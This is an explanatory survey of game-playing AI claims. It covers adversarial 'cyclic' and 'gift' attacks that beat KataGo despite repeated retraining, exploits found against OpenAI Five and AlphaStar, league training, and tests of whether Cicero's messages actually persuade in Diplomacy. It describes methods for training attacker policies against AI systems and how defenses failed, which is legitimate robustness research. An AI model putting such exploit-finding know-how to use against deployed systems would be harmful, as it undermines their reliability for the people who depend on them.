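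Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on networks that had more than twice as much of this training. The attack worked again after small changes to the shape of the ring or of the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human player. At its most successful, retraining raised the attack's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defense. KataGo's developers added the new attack positions to its training in February 2024. Another attacker, which built larger, oblong rings, then beat the May 2024 network.

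They also found a different weakness, which they call the gift attack. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, so that games can't go on forever. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently playing as if it could capture one in return. That capture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position, so a dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life.

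KataGo's network receives the illegal moves as part of its input, so it has the information it needs. The same shape occurs in normal games where the repetition rule makes no difference and the gift is harmless, which may be why the network never learned to check whether the rule applies. The trick takes only two or three moves, and a deeper search usually detects it. It still worked well at 512 visits, above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to be superhuman, but its success rate fell faster at high visits than that of the cyclic attacks.

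Tseng and colleagues next tried to defend KataGo by training it against the original attacker, training the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeating this for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go. With a little search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the training did not produce a general defense against rings. The attacker from the last round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions learned to win with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

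The table shows how often each new attack won. The results for the 2022 and May 2023 networks come from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | Cyclic, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
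| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
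| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |

The rows don't rank the defenses fairly, because the attackers had different amounts of training. But the defenses did have some effect. No attacker matched the original 97% at high visits, and Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computing power for each percentage point of win rate against a defended network. They think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make the computing power needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. Tseng and colleagues are less hopeful about defenses that address one attack at a time, since the next variant kept succeeding.

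The last defense used a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which analyze the board by combining information from small neighborhoods of points. That might explain why they failed on a large ring, whose shape can't be seen within any small neighborhood. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. They estimate that it played at a professional level, and just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. It still lost to cyclic attacks, including the original one.

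That result makes self-play the main suspected cause. A program that practises only against itself rarely faces an opponent that builds a ring on purpose, so it can play millions of games without correcting a wrong rule about rings. Tseng and colleagues consider this explanation likely but haven't tested it directly.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

After the cyclic attack became public, people disagreed about whether "superhuman" still applied to Go programs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that people had again been too hasty in crediting machines with superhuman intelligence. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which he co-wrote, describes KataGo as superhuman throughout.

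Part of this disagreement is about the word "superhuman". If it means stronger than the best people in ordinary play, KataGo qualifies, however often it loses to a specialised attack. Russell was talking about intelligence, which suggests an understanding of the game that would carry over to strange positions. The attacks are good evidence for that narrower criticism, because a program that can't tell that a ring of stones is about to die lacks something that most human beginners have.

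Defenders of KataGo can object that nobody has tested people in the same way. An attacker had to play enormous numbers of games against a frozen copy of KataGo before it found the ring attack. If researchers could train an attacker in the same way against a professional who never learned from the games, it would probably find reliable ways of winning too. Professionals do learn from their defeats, whereas the frozen KataGo lost to the same attack a thousand times in a row.

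The objection is reasonable. It would be surprising if any human were unexploitable, and Wang and colleagues themselves say that every player of a game as complex as Go must have weak spots. But this doesn't explain why KataGo's mistakes are so crude. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not, a standard that doesn't require freezing a human player. KataGo fails this standard, as did every defended version they tested.

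The failure matters little to most users, because these rings almost never arise unless someone is trying to make one, and professionals can still trust KataGo's judgment of normal positions. It would matter to someone who bet on KataGo beating every opponent, or who took its record as proof that such a strong program must have learned to recognise a surrounded group. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so their results don't establish how often strong programs for other games have similar weaknesses.

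### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's training run, which began in November 2020, continues, and by 2026 volunteers had contributed more than 95 million games to it, according to the project's training site. In March and April 2026 the site added two strong networks from a contributor called hzy and the company ZhiziGo, and the larger is now its strongest network with a reliable rating. The site warns that its Elo ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another. By August the project had also released transformer-based networks. The analysis service AI Sensei reports that these make fewer mistakes in complicated fights at about the same speed.

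None of this shows that the cyclic weakness is gone. The vision transformer experiment gives no reason to expect that a new type of network will remove it. The introduction to Go Magic's interview with Wu, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs handle badly.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

None of these attacks showed how far KataGo was ahead of the best humans when both sides simply tried to play well. In July 2026, Shin played three games against it in a television studio in Seoul.

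Shin took Black and started each game with two stones already on the board. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts this head start at about 17 points. now 財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin started the third game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. That estimate assumes that both sides play equally well from then on.

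Shin also had far more time, with five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 or 299, depending on the report |
| July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin won by playing normal Go. Before the match he had hoped to win all three games, but after the first he thought even one win would be difficult. In the second game he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and then tried to protect his lead. The middle of that game went badly enough that at one point he thought he would lose. The third game had no major fight.

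The margins suggest that KataGo played better than Shin in every game. If he started 18.5 points ahead, KataGo overcame the whole deficit in the first game and gained about 14 points on him in the second and 7 in the third. These figures are rough, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points to avoid risk. Still, if Shin lost about 7 points even in his best game, he would have little hope of winning from an equal start.

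The gap between top professionals and programs is smaller than some people had assumed. Before programs became strong, Go players guessed that a top professional would need about three handicap stones against a perfect opponent. Shin needed two stones and a time advantage against KataGo, which roughly fits that guess because KataGo isn't perfect.

Three games can't measure the gap precisely. If Shin's chance of winning each game under these conditions had been one in four, he would still have won at least two of the three about 16% of the time. The gap also depends on the time limits. According to KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed may be worth 150 to 250 Elo points in games between its networks. A longer limit would therefore probably have made KataGo harder to beat, though the gain is likely to shrink at the depth it was already searching. KataGo may also be worse at coming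 from behind against people than its strength suggests, because its search assumes replies as good as its own and so doesn't specifically favor traps that only a human would fall into.

Shin's result and Pelrine's measure different things. Pelrine, an amateur, gave KataGo nine stones and won. Shin, who would beat Pelrine easily in a normal game, received two stones and lost once. Pelrine's wins show how badly KataGo can fail against someone who knows its weakness, but they don't show that he is the stronger player. Shin's games show roughly how much stronger KataGo is than the best human when the human plays for territory in the usual way. A version of KataGo that handled rings of stones correctly could have lost to Shin by the same score, and a much stronger version could still lose to Pelrine.

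Many headlines left out the handicap. After the first game, the headline of 이 (2026), *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, described a wall that even Shin could not get over, without mentioning that he had lost with a head start. The South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* included the handicap after the second game, when 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reported that "humanity's representative" had overtaken AI with two stones. Three days later, the same newspaper printed 권 (2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, whose headline described Shin as surpassing AI and giving hope for "human intelligence", with no mention of the stones.

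In September, PC Gamer brought the story to a wider audience with *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Its opening sentence calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo and dates the win to July 21, but he had already beaten it on July 19, and Pelrine had beaten it more than three years earlier. *Segye Ilbo*'s report on the second game more carefully called Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game and noted the two-stone handicap.

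## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: victories under special conditions

In April 2019, a program from the AI company OpenAI beat OG, the world champions at the video game Dota 2, in two straight games. In January, DeepMind had announced that its program AlphaStar had won all ten of its test games against two professional StarCraft II players. Both games seemed harder for computers than chess or Go, because players act continuously, see only part of the map, and give thousands of commands in each game. But the Dota 2 match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters. AlphaStar played one of StarCraft II's three factions on a single map, and it saw the game in a way no human player can.

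### The one-against-one bot of 2017

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and spends gold earned during the game on items that make the hero stronger. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base, along routes defended by towers. A game takes about 45 minutes. Some tournaments also include one-against-one games.

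OpenAI started with the one-against-one game. Its *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that "beats the world's top professionals" under "standard tournament rules". The bot had learned by self-play. It beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage at The International, the game's main tournament. Earlier that week it had won all ten games against Arteezy and all six against Sumail, whom OpenAI called the top one-against-one player in the world. According to Dot Esports, both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend, in all three matches.

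OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days after the announcement, reports that the bot also lost some games to professionals. Pajkatt, another professional, won one game out of three by buying a healing item unusually early. The bot had never played anyone who did this, so OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training. Sumail lost every game to the newest version but won two of three against the version from the day before.

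OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament try to beat the bot by any means, and they played over 1,000 games. Dot Esports reports that by the end of the day, non-professional players had claimed all 50 prizes offered for beating it.

Players beat the bot in three ways. Some got the enemy creeps to chase them around the map in a growing crowd, until the bot's tower fell without the creeps' protection. Others bought two cheap items that made their hero faster than the bot's, killed it early, and used the advantage to kill it again. Others landed three to five hits with Shadow Fiend's damage spell in quick succession at the start, which took a lot of skill and is better described as outplaying the bot than tricking it. The first two methods put the bot in situations it hadn't met in training, and OpenAI acknowledged that such situations could still confuse it.

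The bot also reacted faster than human players. In a post introducing its next system, OpenAI (2018) gave the bot's reaction time as 67 milliseconds, while people typically take about 250 to react to something they see. Standard tournament rules don't limit reaction times, because no human player needs such a limit. Even so, dozens of professionals practised against the bot in the following months. Blitz, a Dota commentator and former professional player, said the bot had changed how people thought about one-against-one games.

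### OpenAI Five's losses in 2018

OpenAI Five, the system for the full game, used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. It started from random play and learned entirely by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Unlike AlphaGo or a chess program, it did not search during a game. The network took in the visible state of the game as a long list of numbers and chose an action several times a second.

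On August 5, 2018, OpenAI Five beat a team of former professionals and other very strong players by two games to one. According to OpenAI (2018), the choice of heroes seemed to matter a lot. The program could estimate its chance of winning from the two line-ups alone. After both teams had chosen their heroes for the first game, it estimated its chance at 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. The program won that game in less than half the usual time. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes, and the audience deliberately picked a bad team. The program estimated its chance at 2.9% and lost.

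Later that month, OpenAI Five lost to two stronger teams at The International in Vancouver. The Brazilian team paiN Gaming beat it in 51 minutes, and a team of Chinese stars beat it in 45. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, both teams took time to trap the bots in situations they couldn't escape.

The conditions had also changed. In the earlier match, every hero had its own indestructible courier, a unit that delivers items. The couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so the program had learned to attack almost without pause. In Vancouver each team had one courier, which the enemy could kill, as in the normal game. The program had trained under this rule for only six days. A third party also chose the line-ups, so the program couldn't gain an advantage by picking better heroes. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says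 the company didn't believe the courier rule had caused the losses. Since the opponents, the line-ups and the rule all changed at once, two games can't show how much each mattered.

The program still played only 18 heroes when OpenAI described the courier rule as the last major difference from what most professionals considered "Real Dota". Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that a limited set of heroes made the game "very different" from Dota at the highest level.

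### The win over OG

OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 on April 13, 2019. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement since Vancouver mainly to training with eight times as much computing power. By then the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. It won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost in Vancouver, although that figure somewhat overstates the improvement because the older version had trained on earlier rules.

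*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the win over OG demonstrates superhuman performance. Two games are weak evidence for that, since an equally strong team would win both a quarter of the time. The program had also won series against two other professional teams, Alliance and SG Esports, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

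The more important qualification is that the match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. This reduced the number of ways to form two teams of five from about 2 × 10^16 to 4,900,896, a factor of over four billion. Professionals spend years learning how heroes work together and against each other, and most of that knowledge did not apply in this match.

The small set also helped the program choose its team. Berner and colleagues calculated its estimated chance of winning for every possible pair of teams in advance. During the selection, the program could then choose the hero that would leave it best off whatever OG chose next. After OG's first pick in the first game, its estimated chance of winning rose from 53% to 65%. Nobody could calculate the chances for every pair of teams with 117 heroes, though a program might manage with a rougher method.

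OpenAI had tried to add more heroes, training versions with up to 25 for several weeks. These reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, but they weren't improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match. OpenAI thought the problem was solvable, but it never demonstrated this because it retired the program from competition after the match and a final public test.

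Other restrictions were smaller. The match excluded a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, not the neural network, controlled the courier and decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. The program could see all the available information at once, whereas a person has to click on different parts of the map and open menus. Berner and colleagues don't think this biased the comparison much. The program took 217 milliseconds on average to react, up from 80 in June 2018, so its reaction time was no longer an obvious advantage.

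### What the public Arena showed

OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five online from April 18 to 21, in an event called Arena, to find out whether people could reliably exploit it. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games to 29 teams.

The total includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Some teams left right after the heroes were chosen. Berner and colleagues note that a few of these players probably left for technical or personal reasons. If all abandoned games are excluded, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so the rule made little difference to the win rate. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs the 4,075 wins, which exclude abandoned games, with the 99.4% rate, which includes them.

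Most teams never beat the program, but a few beat it repeatedly, and one won ten games. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, the chance of a given team winning three given games in a row would be about one in five million. The successful teams must have been much stronger than average, found tactics that worked, or both. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that the program didn't learn during the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked.

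Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written bots suffer from. The results support him. The first human win took 459 games, and most of the players who won held the game's highest rank. The one-against-one bot had lost to much weaker players within a day. But a lack of easy exploits doesn't mean that OpenAI Five had no exploitable weaknesses. Players had only four days to look for them, whereas researchers found the cyclic attack on KataGo about three years after its release.

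### How AlphaStar's league worked

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other. They can see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. Each player chooses one of three factions, called races: Terran, Zerg or Protoss. Professionals usually specialise in one.

No single strategy is best in StarCraft II. An early attack can beat a player who is investing in a larger economy but fail against one who has prepared defenses. Simple self-play, in which a program always trains against its latest version, can therefore cycle through the same strategies without making the program harder to beat. A rock-paper-scissors program that starts by playing rock, for example, would learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, with each version beating the one before it.

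DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how the company trained its StarCraft II program. The program first learned to imitate people from recordings of their games, which was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind then made copies of this network and had them play one another in a league. It periodically froze some of the players and added new ones copied from them. The frozen players stayed in the league as opponents, so new players still had to be able to beat old strategies.

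Players in the league also had different goals: one might train to beat a particular rival, and another to beat a wide range of rivals while building many units of a certain type. This kept the league from settling on a single style. After 14 days, in which each player had up to 200 years' worth of practice, DeepMind calculated a Nash equilibrium of the league, a mixture of players that no other player in the league could beat on average. DeepMind drew AlphaStar's players for the matches from that mixture.

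The equilibrium covered only the strategies in the league, so a human could still beat the mixture with a strategy that no league player had discovered. Similarly, in a rock-paper-scissors league where nobody had tried scissors, paper would rank as the best strategy, even though scissors beats it.

### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar played its test matches in December 2018, and DeepMind announced the results on January 24, 2019. AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind called the program the first AI to defeat a top professional and wrote that the matches took place "under professional match conditions" and "without any game restrictions".

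The ten straight wins are unlikely to be luck, since an equally strong player would win ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. The phrase "without any game restrictions" is more questionable. Unlike OpenAI Five's opponents, TLO and MaNa could use all the units and abilities of the race they played. But every game was Protoss against Protoss, one of six possible pairings of races, and used the same map. TLO was a professional Zerg player, so MaNa, a Protoss specialist, was a much better test. DeepMind disclosed all this in the announcement and said that the same training method would work for any race, but it hadn't yet shown that.

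The humans also faced a different agent from the league in each game, whereas a human opponent can change strategy between games but is still the same player. If MaNa noticed a weakness in one game, his next opponent might not have it.

AlphaStar saw the game through what DeepMind calls the raw interface, which listed all the units visible anywhere on the map, with their positions, health and other properties. A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move the camera to see the rest. AlphaStar also gave its orders directly to the game, naming the units and the target, so it could never misclick or press the wrong key. It still couldn't see enemy units that its own units hadn't spotted.

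DeepMind had already started to address the difference in view. After the December matches, it trained a version that had to move a camera and could see only what was on its screen. MaNa beat this version during the announcement, which DeepMind streamed live. Korzekwa (2019), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies progress in AI, says in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that MaNa exploited AlphaStar's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

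Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. Controlling the camera may have been too hard for AlphaStar. It may have needed more training, since this version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the versions that had beaten MaNa. In the league, those earlier versions had beaten versions with about seven days of training 94% of the time. Or AlphaStar may have had obvious weaknesses all along, and MaNa needed a few games to find one. One game isn't enough to settle the question, but Korzekwa thinks the first two explanations are more likely, though he can't rule out the third.

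### The dispute over speed

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. A fast player can beat a larger army by controlling many units separately, pulling back damaged ones and concentrating fire on the weakest enemies. Even simple bots can do this far better than people. A program could therefore win through speed despite poor strategy.

DeepMind seemed to answer this concern in its announcement. AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions per minute over its matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or the raw interface.

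Players objected that average actions per minute (APM) don't show what happens in fights. On January 29, DeepMind added to its announcement that TLO's APM was so high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command many times, and that AlphaStar's "effective APM bursts are sometimes higher than both players". DeepMind thus conceded an important part of the objection but left its conclusion unchanged.

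Korzekwa examined the recordings of AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa and 15 games between human professionals. MaNa was faster than AlphaStar in their second game, on average and at his peak. But he reached his peak early, while rapidly switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, while giving precise orders that mattered. Korzekwa therefore compared the fastest five-second bursts in combat separately.

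| Measure | AlphaStar's APM | Human APM |
|---|---|---|
| Average, second game against MaNa | 180 | 270 (MaNa) |
| Fastest five seconds, same game | 495 | 615 (MaNa) |
| Fast bursts in combat | Over 400 in 14 cases, and over 500 in six | Mostly 200 to 350, with none clearly above 450 |
| Lowest combat peak in a game it or they won | Just under 500 | 215 |

At 500 APM, a player gives about 42 commands in five seconds. In the combat Korzekwa measured, a winning human player needed no more than about 18 in any five seconds. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed.

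Korzekwa was less certain than many of DeepMind's critics, however. Some human bursts in combat were above 450, but they seemed to include repeated clicks or orders to buildings elsewhere, and he couldn't always separate these from orders to fighting units. The Finnish player Serral, one of the best in the world, once gave 100 commands in ten seconds, but about a third came from holding down a key. When Korzekwa added pointless commands to a game of his own, his APM rose from 50 to 130, and he thought he had played about equally well.

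His measurements had other problems. He decided for himself which moments counted as combat, although he wasn't an expert player. His software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters because each measurement covered only five seconds. He found fast players by asking people on Reddit, so he may have missed faster ones. Even perfect measurements wouldn't show whether a slower AlphaStar would have lost, because good strategy can make up for some lack of speed.

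DeepMind's own evidence was also inconclusive. In training, the camera version had become almost as strong as a new version with the raw interface, based on ratings from games within the league. That suggests the wider view wasn't decisive, at least against other league players. But the comparison changed only the view, so it couldn't show the effect of fast bursts in combat.

### The version published in *Nature*

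In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the ladder, the public ranking system that matches players of similar strength, against European players who had agreed to take part. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that October, reported the results. AlphaStar now played all three races, with a separate network for each. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

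After consulting professional players, DeepMind had limited AlphaStar to a camera view and to at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. One action could select a group of units and give it an order, which takes a person at least two steps, so the limit isn't directly comparable to human APM. Still, the limit ruled out the fastest bursts of the December matches. In ladder recordings that players believed were of AlphaStar, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 APM, and those weren't in combat.

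The new version addressed most of the complaints about races, view and speed. Playing anonymously also gave a fair measure of its average strength, since most opponents played as they would against a person. Unlike human players, AlphaStar still received lists of units instead of an image of the screen, and it could select its own units outside the camera's view.

Reaching Grandmaster was also a more modest achievement than "superhuman" play. The rank includes only the best 200 players in each region, but the top professionals are much stronger than most of the others. Before the *Nature* paper came out, Korzekwa estimated from the available games that AlphaStar won most of its matches against Grandmasters but wouldn't be the favorite in a rematch with TLO. At Blizzard's convention in November, AlphaStar won most of a handful of informal games against Serral. That suggests it could sometimes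 beat even the best players, but a few demonstration games are far weaker evidence than the ladder results.

The ladder games also did not test AlphaStar against opponents who could study it and play it repeatedly. The recordings gave some reason to expect weaknesses. Korzekwa describes the program trapping its own units behind its buildings, crowding them into dangerous narrow passages and sticking with tactics that weren't working. Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator ranked below Grandmaster, beat an account that was probably AlphaStar and noticed only near the end how strangely it played.

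### League training in a fighting game

In January 2019, DeepMind suggested that its league finds the approaches "least likely to go wrong" and hoped that the method could help make AI systems safer. For the *Nature* version, it made the search for weaknesses more systematic by dividing the league into three groups. Main agents train against themselves and all earlier players, main exploiters train only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole league (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*, Princeton dissertation).

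The dissertation also reprints an experiment that tested this method in the fighting game Street Fighter II. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained programs with league training and four other methods, then froze the best program from each method and trained an attacker against it. The attackers won 94% of their games against the league-trained programs and between 88% and 100% against the others.

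People could also beat the programs, and they didn't need a computer to work out how. The programs had learned some sensible responses, such as defending when a human attacked, but a player who stayed on the defensive and timed low kicks well could beat them fairly consistently.

These results don't show that AlphaStar was equally easy to beat. The league-trained fighters were only about as strong as the game's hardest built-in opponent. Li and colleagues used a single server with eight graphics cards, far less computing power than DeepMind had, and trained their programs without recordings of human games. A larger league with a better starting point might have found the low kicks and learned to block them. But the experiment shows that including exploiters in training isn't enough to make a program hard to exploit. As with AlphaGo, nobody outside DeepMind could train an attacker against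 AlphaStar to test how exploitable it was.

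## Diplomacy: how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation

In November 2022, Meta announced that its program Cicero had reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Many people took this as proof that a program had learned to negotiate, although a program can also win at Diplomacy by choosing better moves. In 2024, other researchers measured Cicero's persuasion separately and found that it was less persuasive than the human players it was beating.

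### Why researchers chose Diplomacy

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, each of which can support one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Otherwise the game ends when the remaining players agree to a draw or reach a turn limit, and scores depend on how many centers each player holds.

Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Players then submit their orders, which take effect simultaneously. Every unit has the same strength, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which often belongs to another player. Much of the negotiation is about this support. No agreement is binding, so a player who has promised to support a neighbor's attack can instead order the same unit to invade the neighbor, who finds out only when the orders take effect.

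Earlier programs could learn chess, Go or two-player poker entirely by playing against themselves. Diplomacy players need allies, and a program trained only against itself can settle on conventions that no human shares. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-play program that was superhuman at a two-player version without conversation. It played badly among several humans because it didn't behave as human allies expect. Pluribus had learned six-player poker without human data, but poker players have few opportunities to cooperate.

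Noam Brown, who had built Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, joined the project in 2019. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, he expected it to take a decade.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero learned from 125,261 games that people had played online. About 40,000 of them included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total.

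On each turn, Cicero began by predicting what everyone would do. An imitation model used the board and the conversations to estimate how likely a human player was to choose each possible set of orders. Such a model is easily misled by false claims. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who says they are glad Cicero has agreed to leave Paris. In human games, people wrote such messages only after a real agreement, so an agent following the model might leave Paris even if there was no agreement and the move was a blunder.

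A planner therefore adjusted the predictions by assuming that players also want to do well:

new probability of a move ∝ imitation model's probability × exp(expected value of the move / λ)

The expected values came from a network trained by self-play, during which the same formula kept the program's play close to human play. The higher λ is, the more weight the planner gives the imitation model. Suppose a neighbor has promised peace, the imitation model gives a 10% chance that they will attack anyway, and attacking would be worth 1 point more to them. With λ at 10, the planner predicts an 11% chance of an attack, so it still expects the neighbor to keep the promise. With λ at 0.5, the chance rises to 45%. The planner repeated this calculation for all the players, because the value of each player's move depends on what the others do.

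Cicero then chose its best move against these predictions. It also gave some weight to what a human would do after the same conversations, but with a much smaller λ than it used for other players. Other players' messages therefore affected Cicero's predictions of their moves more than its own promises affected its moves.

Cicero based each message on a pair of intended moves, one for itself and one for the recipient. Its own was the move it currently planned to make. For the recipient, it picked the move that helped Cicero most among those the recipient would probably make or would benefit from. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small even for 2022, then turned these moves into a message, such as a request for support or an offer of help. It had learned to do this from human messages labeled with the moves they seemed to be about.

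Finally, filters removed bad messages. Sixteen classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a small test. Another filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intended moves. Cicero also estimated how each message would change the other players' moves, and blocked messages that would hurt its own position, such as a warning to someone it was about to attack.

Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. A message could therefore describe Cicero's plan accurately when it was sent but be out of date a few minutes later.

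### Forty anonymous games

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league. It scored an average of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Someone who played only twice could rank high through luck, so Cicero's second place among the 19 participants who had played at least five games is more informative. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

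"More than double the average score" slightly overstates Cicero's lead. The scores in a game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero gained lowered its opponents' average. Seven equally strong players would average 14.3% each. Cicero scored 1.8 times that, which is still a large advantage to sustain over 40 games.

The league gave players only five minutes per turn to negotiate. A person has to divide those minutes among up to six conversations, while a program can write to everybody at once. Cicero sometimes contradicted itself, but no message during the games indicated that anyone thought they were talking to a program. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this was partly because of the time pressure, and suggest games with longer negotiations as a harder test.

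Nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were playing a program, although the website had a general notice about AI research. The opponents came from an open league, so the results compare Cicero with keen online players, not specifically with the world's best.

The title and abstract of the *Science* paper claim human-level performance, which the results support. Meta went further, calling Cicero an agent that "negotiates, persuades, and cooperates with people" and a breakthrough toward AI that has mastered these skills. It also wrote that Cicero negotiated so effectively that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". The journal's editor wrote that AI had "mastered Diplomacy".

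The 40 games could not support the claims about negotiation, because a final score combines the effects of good moves and good conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues also had experts rate a sample of unfiltered messages. The experts judged 87% consistent with the state of the game and 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, and rated 37% as notably high quality compared with an average human's. These are good results for a small language model, but they don't show whether the messages changed other players' minds.

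Early commentators in Communications of the ACM were "frankly impressed" that Meta had made planning and language work together. They also pointed out that game theory, which guided Cicero's strategy, is a theory of actions, not language.

### Measuring persuasion separately

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's skill at negotiation from its skill at strategy. Meta had released Cicero's code, so they could run it themselves.

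The first experiment consisted of 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four played silently. In a third of the games, the three talking copies used Cicero's full language. In another third, only the parts of messages about game actions got through. In the rest, the recipient of each message instead got a random one from an old game, with the same sender, recipient and in-game year.

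The type of message made little difference. Copies that could exchange only information about game actions did best, finishing with 0.2 more supply centers than copies that sent random messages. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could be zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

This is good evidence that Cicero's messages hardly affected other copies of Cicero, but much weaker evidence about people. Cicero's planner discounts any message that it would be unwise to believe, whereas a person might be more easily charmed or offended. The interval also includes a gain of almost one center, which matters when the average player has fewer than five. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to repeat the test against humans with a version of Cicero limited to game information. They planned only five to ten games, which is too few to detect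 anything but a very large change in its win rate.

They then ran 24 games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums, for a total of over 200 player-hours. Each game had two to four humans, and Cicero played the other powers. Turns lasted ten minutes. The players knew that some of their opponents were programs, and they marked every message they sent or received as truthful or as a lie.

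Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally strong, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average and 20 or more only about 1% of the time. In each of the seven powers, copies of Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average than humans did. As Austria, for example, they averaged 7.9 centers and humans averaged 1.0.

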